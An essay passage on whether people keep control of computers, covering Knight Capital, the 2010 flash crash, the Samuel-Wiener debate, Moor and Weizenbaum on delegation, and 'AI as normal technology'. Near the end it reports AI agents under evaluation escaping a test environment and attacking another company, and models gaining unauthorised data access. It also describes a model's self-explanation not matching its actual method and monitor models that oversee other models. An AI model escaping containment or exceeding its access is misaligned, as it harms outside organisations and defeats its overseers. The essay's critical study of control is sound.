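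"Nobody understands it" can mean different things. No single engineer understands the whole of an airliner, but for any part of it someone can find the drawings and work out what it does. The same is often true of a program. A lecture at the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates Weizenbaum's claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Its engineers could in principle have traced any move through the calculation, though this would have taken a great deal of time. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest for systems where nobody recorded why the parts are as they are. The Australian benefit software was a much milder case, because the department's staff could still have worked out what it did.

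### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial markets offer a good test of these arguments, because programs trade there far faster than people can and regulators investigate the failures in detail. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than 460 million dollars because of a fault in one program. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the order's findings.

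The program was a router. It took a customer's order, such as one for 1,000 shares, and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought all the shares. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had done the same job and used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

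In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one else checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it did not want, and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of others that it did not have.

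The fault was ruinously fast, costing Knight roughly 10 million dollars a minute. Some of the unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. If the total there had built up at an even pace, it would have passed the limit in about a second. But the fault lasted 45 minutes, which was long enough for someone to shut the system off, and SEC investigators found that senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened.

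Their trouble was much like the ataxia Wiener described. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from. In the hour and a half or so before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails naming a "Power Peg disabled" error, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the bug while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made things worse.

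That last mistake is very close to what Weizenbaum feared, because people changed a system they did not understand and the change did more harm than the original fault. Power Peg itself followed its remaining instructions exactly. It had not learned any new behavior; programmers had altered it in 2005 and then forgotten it.

Still, Knight's case doesn't show that programs must outrun their makers. The SEC treated the loss of control as something the firm could and should have prevented. It concluded that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the episode. An automatic limit could also have stopped the orders, and one of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. The firm paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires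 brokers to control such risks.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" two years earlier involved many firms, and no single program had broken down. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main American share indices were already down by more than 4 per cent that afternoon. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

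The investigators paid particular attention to one large sale. A fund manager, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed of Kansas when quoting the report, wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. It used a program that sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Presumably the rule was meant to keep the sale in proportion to what the market could absorb. But volume can rise when demand does not, so the rule was, in Wiener's sense, a colourful imitation of that purpose. When there were too few lasting buyers, high-speed trading firms began to pass the same contracts rapidly among themselves. If they trade 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, the volume rises by 10,000, and the program sells another 900 although no new investor has bought anything.

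A different program ended the slide in the E-Mini. The Chicago exchange where it trades, run by CME Group, has a mechanism called stop logic. According to the industry body FIA, stop logic is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell when the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. At 2:45:28 p.m., stop logic paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers came back, and prices began to rise.

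It is hard to know how much the pause helped. An article published by IFM (2011) notes that the contract reached its lowest price of the day at exactly that moment, which fits the view that the pause stopped the fall. CME Group had an interest in crediting the pause, but the regulators' slides (SEC, 2010) also date the rebound from the stop logic. The recovery was far from complete. According to FIA, the difference between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but there were still many fewer orders waiting than before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second crisis began at about 2:45 in individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. The fund manager's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

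The timing argument applies better to the end of this episode than to the minutes before it. The fund manager had 13 minutes before the pause to switch off its program, so the speed of computers alone doesn't explain why it kept running. Its staff would have needed to see that their own sale was adding to the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In the last seconds before 2:45:28, however, only a machine could have stopped the market in time, because no committee could have noticed the cascade, understood it and agreed to act so quickly.

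### Whether an automatic stop is human control

Nobody decided at 2:45 that trading should pause but, as with the thermostat, people had set the rule beforehand. The exchange's staff had chosen when trading should stop, for how long and what traders could do meanwhile. They had operational control over the rule that controlled the market for five seconds. So it seems too strict to say that control requires a person to make the decision at the time, and that humans therefore did not control the market when control mattered most.

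An automatic stop also requires less foresight from its designers than Wiener's argument might suggest. They only need to describe one condition bad enough to interrupt the machine, which is usually far easier than writing a complete purpose for it, because that would require foreseeing everything they care about. A Knight engineer could have written "send no more orders once the firm's position passes this limit" without knowing anything about Power Peg.

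But such a rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. The pause in Chicago did not prevent the trouble in individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short if a major news event moved the market. Five seconds also gives people very little time to read a screen and place orders, and many of the orders that revived the market probably came from other programs. People exercised control in advance by setting the exchange's rule, but the pause may not have given them any further control.

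Stopping also has to be safe. Traders can usually wait for five seconds, but a pilot cannot pause an aircraft in mid-air. When the Australian Secretary paused the automatic cancellations, job seekers kept their income, but pausing the payments would have left them with nothing to live on. Where there is no safe point at which to stop, an automatic stop gives people little protection, and Wiener's demand that they get the purpose right at the start applies in full.

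### How far developers can explain learned models

Samuel could follow his program's learning fairly easily. At frequent intervals it printed the 12 leading terms with a measure of how well each was doing, and he knew what they meant because he had defined every term. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights or more, and no programmer has attached a meaning to any of them. Its developers know how they trained it and can read every weight, but they can't tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer.

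Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing explanations. A model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or a tone of flattery. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the answers change as expected. If strengthening the pattern for a city makes the model bring up that city in unrelated conversations, they have good evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes. Researchers can also trace how some patterns lead to others as the model answers a single question.

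By 2025 this work had explained some behaviour, and by 2026 developers were using it in some pre-release tests of their models. But leading developers acknowledged that they did not fully understand how their own models worked. Their tracing methods captured only part of what happened inside a model, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that a person needed hours to make sense of the result even for a short text, although the model had produced its answer in seconds. This is close to the situation Wiener described in 1960, in which people can understand the machine, but not as quickly as it acts.

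People can ask a model how it reached an answer, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. These accounts are often useful evidence, but developers have found that they do not always match what led to the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, with carrying.

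Developers have some control over a model they only partly understand. They can test it on thousands of cases, restrict what it can reach and switch it off, much as Samuel could go back to an earlier version of his program. But tests show how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, and an explanation of how the model works would help developers predict what it will do in others. Developers also use a second model to watch the first and stop it if something looks wrong, because people cannot read everything fast enough. This resembles the pause in Chicago, except that the exchange's staff could state the condition that would halt trading. If the second model is itself learned, nobody can write down exactly what will make it intervene.

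## The view that computers remain instruments of people and institutions

Some people hold that a computer, however fast or clever, is something that people use. Arthur Samuel held this view even though his checkers program learned, at least for a time, to play better than he did. He thought Wiener was wrong to be alarmed, and in September 1960 he published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science*, where the article had appeared four months earlier. How much this view implies about control is less clear than Samuel supposed.

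### Samuel's reply to Wiener

"A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, only what people put in comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

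In the checkers program, the intention to win was Samuel's. If the program gave mobility a heavy weight, that was what he called a subsidiary intention, because he wrote the procedure that set the weight but didn't choose the weight himself.

Samuel claims that a machine does nothing without human instruction. He offered this as a reply to Wiener, but the reply works only if it also shows that people foresee or govern what the machine does. A machine can follow human instructions without anyone doing either. A student can write a few lines of code that print the thousandth prime number without knowing that it is 7,919. She doesn't foresee the output, but she does govern it, because the program prints exactly what she asked for. Knight Capital's staff neither foresaw nor governed the orders their router sent. Every order followed from instructions that programmers had written, but nobody managed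 to stop the orders in time. Nobody had intended to buy the shares either, so a machine can follow its instructions and still do something that the people who wrote them did not intend.

An article in the American computer magazine Creative Computing (1977) made a similar point about machines that learn. It argued that if a computer ever thinks or creates, it will do so because a program gave it the capacity, but that this does not mean the programmer can accurately predict what the program will do.

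Wiener's argument about timing depended only on the second claim being false. He had never said that machines have wills, and Samuel knew this. Samuel (1981) drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper, in which Wiener had written that the danger of machines lay in their embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and not in any independent will. Samuel thought that this conclusion still held, but he said that Wiener's later writings showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

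By then Samuel could also argue from experience. Computers had taken over far more information handling than Wiener had expected, and Samuel thought they had contributed a great deal to human progress and that the fears had proved largely unjustified. This experience is reasonable evidence about the first decades of computing, but it doesn't show that people can always stop a fast machine in time. Samuel concluded that people should delegate more to machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that some perplexing problems ought, in all justice, to go to machines.

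### Johnson on landmines and learning programs

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) defended a stronger version of Samuel's position. She argued that computer systems are moral entities, because people build their intentions into them, but that they are not moral agents. Her version avoids the impression Samuel's can give that computers are morally neutral and only their users matter.

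Johnson's argument starts from a standard philosophical account of action. Someone acts when a mental state, which must include an intention to act, causes an outward event that affects a being it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers meet most of these conditions. For example, something inside a computer can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she thinks computers lack the intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary and who each have a gun within reach. Only John forms the intention to shoot, so he shoots and Jack does not. Johnson locates human freedom in this difference and thinks no computer has that freedom.

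This is the weakest part of her case. She concedes that some programs may be non-deterministic, meaning that their design and inputs do not determine what they do, and that nobody can know whether this non-determinism is or will be like human freedom in the way that matters. That uncertainty does not support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents.

Most of her account does not depend on that conclusion. Designers make an artefact "poised" to respond to inputs in certain ways, and it stays that way after their work is finished. A search engine's results depend on how its designers built it and on what the user types, even though the designers never specified the result of every possible search. A moral assessment of what someone does with a computer should therefore cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

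Johnson tests this on a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better ways of breaking in as it goes. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says this "makes no difference", because the program learns in the way people programmed it to learn, and the people who built and launched it were taking a risk with consequences they could not foresee.

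She seems right that the program's behaviour is still connected to human choices, but a machine can be a human instrument without being under anyone's control. A landmine has served a human purpose since the day someone designed it. By the time a child walks into the field, the soldiers who laid it may be dead, and perhaps nobody remembers where it is. No human controls the mine, even though it isn't intelligent, doesn't learn, and does nothing quickly until it explodes.

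Johnson acknowledges that deployed systems can behave independently of people, but she resists calling machines agents, largely for a practical reason. If people think of a computer's behaviour as separate from the humans who made it, they are more likely to believe that technology follows its own course, and less likely to examine or change its design. This is close to Winner's complaint about sleepwalking, though Johnson puts more blame on the way people talk.

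### Agents without minds

Two years earlier, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) had proposed a definition of agency that does not require a mind. Under this definition, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can also change state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

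Samuel's program meets all three criteria for someone who sees only the board and the moves. It responds to an opponent's moves, keeps training against itself when no opponent is there, and changes how it chooses moves as it practices. But Samuel could also read the code. At that level of description, the weights were stored numbers updated by a fixed procedure, so it is much less obvious that the program changed its own rules.

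*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, builds on this contrast between the user's view and the designer's. It treats an agent as having a table that determines its behaviour. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. The checkers program is a harder case because it could modify only part of its table, the weights.

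Floridi and Sanders define an agent's morality by a threshold. Suppose a bank's lending model updates itself every week, and a regulator allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points between its refusal rates for equally reliable applicants from two districts. If the model refuses 12 per cent of these applicants from one district and 17 per cent from the other, the gap is 5 points and the model counts as an agent that has done evil. Nobody has to show that anyone at the bank meant to discriminate, and the regulator can act before finding out who was at fault.

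Floridi and Sanders's dispute with Johnson is narrower than the word "evil" suggests. They separate an agent's morality from its responsibility, so they are not proposing to blame the lending model. In the example, people also decided what to measure and where to set the threshold. Brey (2014) suggests a middle course that treats artefacts as "moral factors" within a network of people and things. This gives Floridi and Sanders much of what they want without calling the lending model an agent.

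None of these labels reliably indicates where control fails. The Australian benefit software could not change its own rules, so it would not count as an agent, yet it kept cancelling payments unlawfully. The designer's view is also less reassuring than in Samuel's time, because the developers of a large language model can read every weight and still not know what it will do next.

### What the word "autonomous" leaves out

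*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) attributes much of the public fear of AI to a misunderstanding of the word "autonomy". AI researchers use it to mean machine autonomy, in particular that a program determines its course of action while it runs. Other people take it to mean something like human autonomy, and imagine a machine beyond human control.

They illustrate what the researchers mean by autonomy with a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on criteria in its code. If two companies tie, one version of the program messages its user and waits for an answer, while another takes the first company in alphabetical order or picks one at random. The second version is more autonomous, but only because its designers chose to leave the user out. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also needs no help, but they don't count it as autonomous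 because its author fixed every step when writing the code.

Johnson and Verdicchio use the term *sociotechnical blindness* for overlooking the people involved at every stage of an AI system. They want "AI system" to mean the software together with the people who decide to launch it, set the terms on which it operates, and monitor and maintain it. In Australia's home care scheme, someone might say that an algorithm decided how much help an older person would get. The wider description adds that officials decided to use the algorithm and that the law gave assessors no power to override it. This description is better because it includes decisions that people could reverse.

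The phrase "instruments of people and institutions" can cover very different arrangements. The algorithms in that scheme, for example, may be good instruments of the government while the assessor and the older person have no control over them.

Johnson and Verdicchio are perhaps too quick to treat the public's worry as confusion. They describe a robot that waters all the gardens in an area, and observe that the more autonomous a machine is, the less attention its owners will probably pay to it. The owners then don't know what the robot's sensors have detected, so they can't predict where it will go. On this account, losing track of a machine is a normal result of delegating work to it. The owners can often regain control if the robot has an off switch and they notice in time that it is flooding a garden. But listing the people around a system shows only who might intervene, so someone still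 has to check that they can.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known current form of the position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" despite their importance, and reject the idea that it is about to become a superintelligence to which the lessons of earlier technologies would not apply. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and predict that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

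In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their view partly on how long a new capability takes to affect society. Developers must turn a model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each step is slow and gives somebody a chance to intervene. For example, a doctor who might hand a diagnosis to a chatbot also has to consider malpractice claims, professional codes and the rules on medical devices.

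The other part concerns safety. Many AI researchers are trying to solve *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control a system without solving alignment, that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that it requires no scientific breakthrough. They point to methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. For example, a hospital could let an AI system draft drug orders but require a pharmacist to send them, so that the system could not send an order by itself, whatever its goals were. The hospital could also cut the system off if it drafted more than 50 orders in an hour.

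These two parts involve very different lengths of time. If businesses take twenty years to adopt a technology, legislators have that long to write rules for it, but the operators of a running system may have only seconds to respond. Computer trading was not new in 2012, but that gave Knight's engineers no more time to find the fault. So although slow adoption helps people regulate machines in general, the argument that they can control each machine depends on the safety methods.

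The prediction about work also has a gap, because organisations that find monitoring an AI system slow or expensive may give that task to another AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people don't have to allow this. They reject technological determinism and describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes the position more attractive but harder to test, because if people lost control, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that nobody had followed the prescription.

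### What would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that would count against their view if they turned out to be wrong. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, objected that evolution did not select humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point. They argue that human ability depends less on biology than on tools, including AI, and that better tools will improve the human teams as well. This is a fair answer to Alexander, but it weakens the test, because a team that may use the best available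 AI will hardly do much worse than that AI, even if the people contribute almost nothing. Someone would have to decide in advance which tools the team could use. The persuasion test has a similar difficulty. It would be remarkable if a program raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but many donors would deny that they had acted against their interests.

Neither test measures control directly. People can lose control of a program that cannot forecast elections, as they did with Power Peg, while an excellent forecaster might only answer questions when asked.

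In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which they design better versions of themselves. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this, though that judgement could soon be out of date. They also expected outside limits on building and deploying AI to hold even if it happened. They wrote that an impressive new model would not change their minds, and that a disappointing one should not win them converts, because their argument never depended on AI's capabilities levelling off.

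Some critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for machines that could eventually replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more serious objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls the belief that people can control it without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that the original essay's case against aggressive AI safety laws does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes. The debate was still active in May 2026, when Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, presented the normality of AI as the fundamental question.

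Two months later, an incident at OpenAI provided better evidence about control than any forecasting contest could. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of a test environment and attacked another company. Many people called the agents "rogue". Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, rejected this description in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), because people had trained the model to be unusually persistent and had run it without its safeguards against hacking. In *Fragments* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler compared the episode to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the developers for having insufficient controls. He added that a check at Anthropic had then found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data.

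Samuel would have agreed with Shipper, and both are probably right about where the behaviour came from. The case is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about the development of AI than about its deployment, because these agents were still being tested. They could answer that connecting an agent to real computers is a kind of deployment, and that the methods they recommend would have worked if the developers had applied them properly. They may be right. But if control is not very hard, it is worrying that two of the leading developers failed at it. The prediction that organisations will keep control depends on how they act as well as on what they are able to do.

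## The view that some decisions should not be handed to computers

An organisation with perfect control over its computers would still have to choose which decisions to give them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's claim that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans". His critics mostly agreed that there was a limit, but they placed it elsewhere and for different reasons.

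### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum had written one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. It understood nothing, and *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a calculation that someone can in principle program. Choosing is a product of judgment, which also takes in things that can't be quantified, such as emotions. For example, a family can calculate which of two care homes costs less, but they have to choose whether to move a confused grandmother out of the house she has lived in for fifty years.

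Weizenbaum believed that some decisions should not be handed to computers, however intelligent they became. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by a fellow computer scientist, he said he saw no way to set an upper limit to a computer's intelligence. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person.

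McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm it did in the process. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as objects. He wrote that surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but that many of them end up seeing everyone as an object, including themselves, which would mean that the danger is not limited to machines.

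Weizenbaum's third reason was that some tasks need wisdom. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which he says that nobody now knows how to make computers wise, so people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. In the same passage he says that computers may reach "correct" judicial decisions, but "always and necessarily" on grounds that no human being should accept. These two objections do not fit together well, because a wise computer would answer the first but not the second.

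Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to an argument with two premises: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe. The book's conclusion, on this reading, is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, since we want election officials, for instance, to treat voters as anonymous. He also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an "inner voice" that tells people when an act is wrong, because knowing that someone else has consulted theirs makes nobody safer.

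### Moor on the power and the ability to decide

The philosopher James Moor gave the fullest reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He first addressed the view that computers do not make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting something, such as a card in a card trick. In a broad sense, it includes investigating and weighing the options. Moor thought that Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense, because it found the available moves, evaluated where they led and selected one. He did not think consciousness was essential, since people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

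Others say that the people who use a computer make its decisions. Moor replied that this confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to. Voters give the president that power and use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." His distinction lets someone agree with Samuel that a computer has only the authority people give it, while insisting that they have given it some.

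Moor thought that only evidence could settle how well a computer does a given task. Logic does set some limits. For example, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, but this limit seems to apply to people too. Moor thought that both enthusiasts and critics of artificial intelligence had claimed more than they knew. He gave the example of DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even by the standard of the best chemists, but a novice or worse on most of chemistry.

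Moor then turned to Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable "bases", which could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers. He thought Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either. Moor argued that an outsider may lack information but can be competent once informed. A doctor may treat people of another culture better than any of them could, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one.

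This answers the charge of incompetence better than it answers the worry that patients might receive excellent advice and still come to feel like objects. Researchers could ask patients whether they feel this way, so that worry is also partly empirical. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes an objection that good performance could not answer. It holds that a computer's decisions need not be morally worse than a person's but are different in kind, because someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged them, and someone harmed by a computer cannot say this of the computer. That is true, but the harmed person can still say that the officials who chose to put the computer in charge wronged them.

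### Clear and fuzzy standards

People can judge a decision-maker by its record or by the justifications it gives. Moor argued that how much weight each should get depends on the task. Betting on horses has a clear standard, since the horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor who routinely picks winners need not explain how. The standard for grading essays is fuzzy. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so the best way to check the professor is to ask why a particular essay got a B.

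Moor's main example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. Doctors often have to prescribe before they are certain which bacterium is responsible. A doctor gave MYCIN the laboratory results, and later the patient's allergies and the state of the kidneys and liver. The program applied more than 200 rules, each stating some conditions and what followed from them. The doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and could therefore check its competence without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

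Moor does not report how often experts accept one another's advice, so we cannot tell how good MYCIN's acceptance rate was. If two specialists agree in 80 per cent of cases, MYCIN was nearly as acceptable as a colleague, but if they agree in 98 per cent, it was well behind.

Buchanan, who had co-written a paper on MYCIN, made a similar point in his review of Weizenbaum. He thought a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and people can query its assumptions. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice, so a doctor who found a bad rule in an explanation had found a fault in the program. Today's language models can write a fluent justification for almost anything, but it does not always match how they reached the answer. This weakens the part of Moor's test that he relied on most. A judge can still assess a chatbot's legal argument on its merits,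 but even a superb argument is poor evidence of how the chatbot will decide the next case.

### The limit Moor accepted

Moor considered three rules for keeping decisions from computers and found all of them too simple. The first would bar computers from any decision that people want to make. He agreed that life would be worse if a computer determined which shoe we put on first, but he argued that if computers could save many lives by making medical decisions, that would outweigh people's wish to make them. The second would reserve for people any decision they make better than computers. Moor thought that some work, such as prolonged space travel, might be dull or dangerous enough to justify using a less competent computer.

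Under the third rule, people must always be able to override the computer. Moor imagined that computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and that accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them. He thought this would make a persuasive case for not allowing overrides.

Moor argued that people should not let computers decide basic human goals and values, such as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth, or the priorities among them. By definition, people have no further goals by which to judge these. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let computers change those ends. Moor thought that this ruled out very little, because people rarely change their basic values.

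Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. The points in the imaginary housing office's database, for example, looked like a technical detail but ranked overcrowding above safety. Moor could answer that a person, not a computer, chose the points. But people may not have noticed that a learned model's weights express a priority. People can keep to Moor's limit only if they look for such priorities in the target, the data and the cut-off score, and decide on them openly.

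### When delegation becomes abdication

Moor thought that people remain responsible for any decision they give to a computer, and must ask what the computer is competent to do, how its competence has been shown, and why it is better to use it in that situation than a person. In his example, a company's managers decide to lay off 20 per cent of the staff and the computer only lists the employees with the least seniority, but a spokesman announces that the computer made the decision.

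Today in Science History quotes Weizenbaum as saying that people rely on technology "to escape the burden of acting as an independent agent", and that dependence on computers is the most extreme example. In 1972 he warned that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik asked when it is rational to transfer authority to a computer and when it is irresponsible. He distinguished six senses of "responsible", because a computer may be responsible for a decision in one sense and not in another. Moor had already used one such contrast when he said that a computer can cause an outcome without being morally or legally answerable for it.

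Kuflik examined two complaints against giving computers more control. The first is that people are fallible and so are the devices they build, so people can only partly escape their own unreliability by building more devices. Kuflik accepted this but thought people should still use the computer's memory, speed and stamina. The second, which Kuflik considered the greater danger, is that people could lose touch with the experience behind the programming. Suppose doctors relied on a program like MYCIN for thirty years and stopped working out treatments themselves. If a new resistant strain made some of the program's rules wrong, few doctors could tell.

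The other complaint is that some things are not worth doing unless people do them themselves. Kuflik's examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. A program might fill in every square correctly, but that would defeat the purpose of doing the crossword. He concluded that how an outcome comes about, and through whom, can matter as well as how good it is. This supports part of Weizenbaum's view even if computers decide well. It is less clear how far the argument applies to government. Few people would mind if a computer worked out their tax, but many would want a minister's apology to come from the minister personally.

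Kuflik held that a moral agent can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. People must review, at least periodically, whether the expert is working as authorised, and be ready to withdraw that authority.

In Moor's example of self-driving cars, the passengers give up some operational control because they cannot override the computer on the road. A legislature that studies the accident figures can still ban the cars, so it has delegated control without abdicating it.

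Delegating a decision to a computer is an exercise of control when people can take the decision back, know enough about how the system is performing to tell when they should, and accept that doing so is their job. The power to take it back is not enough alone. The Australian employment department could have stopped its unlawful cancellations at any time, but nobody was checking the software against the amended law. Knowing the system's record is not enough either, because a minister might receive a list of wrongful cancellations every month and reply that these are matters for the computer.

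### Reliable procedures that people cannot follow

A handful of experts could meet all of these conditions on everyone else's behalf, but the legal scholar John Danaher thinks this would not be enough for public decisions. His paper *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He is not thinking of machines that seize power. His main concern is opacity rather than privacy, which he treats as a separate problem about the hidden collection of data.

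A public procedure that coerces people needs legitimacy, meaning a right to its authority over them. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, because a court should not abuse witnesses even when this would produce more accurate verdicts, and a respectful process should still be open to criticism if it leads to terrible decisions. He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if such people exist, others may be unable to follow the reasons for their decisions. In Danaher's version, people must be able to participate in a procedure and understand it for it to be legitimate, and growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

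Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Very different products end up side by side, and workers need the algorithm to find them. They understand the purpose of the system but could not keep track of it themselves. This does little harm in a warehouse. But if a tax authority picked people to investigate in the same way, Danaher argues, it would not be enough to tell them that the program finds likely tax evaders. The people investigated need not know every technical detail, but they must be able to scrutinise and dispute the factors the program uses.

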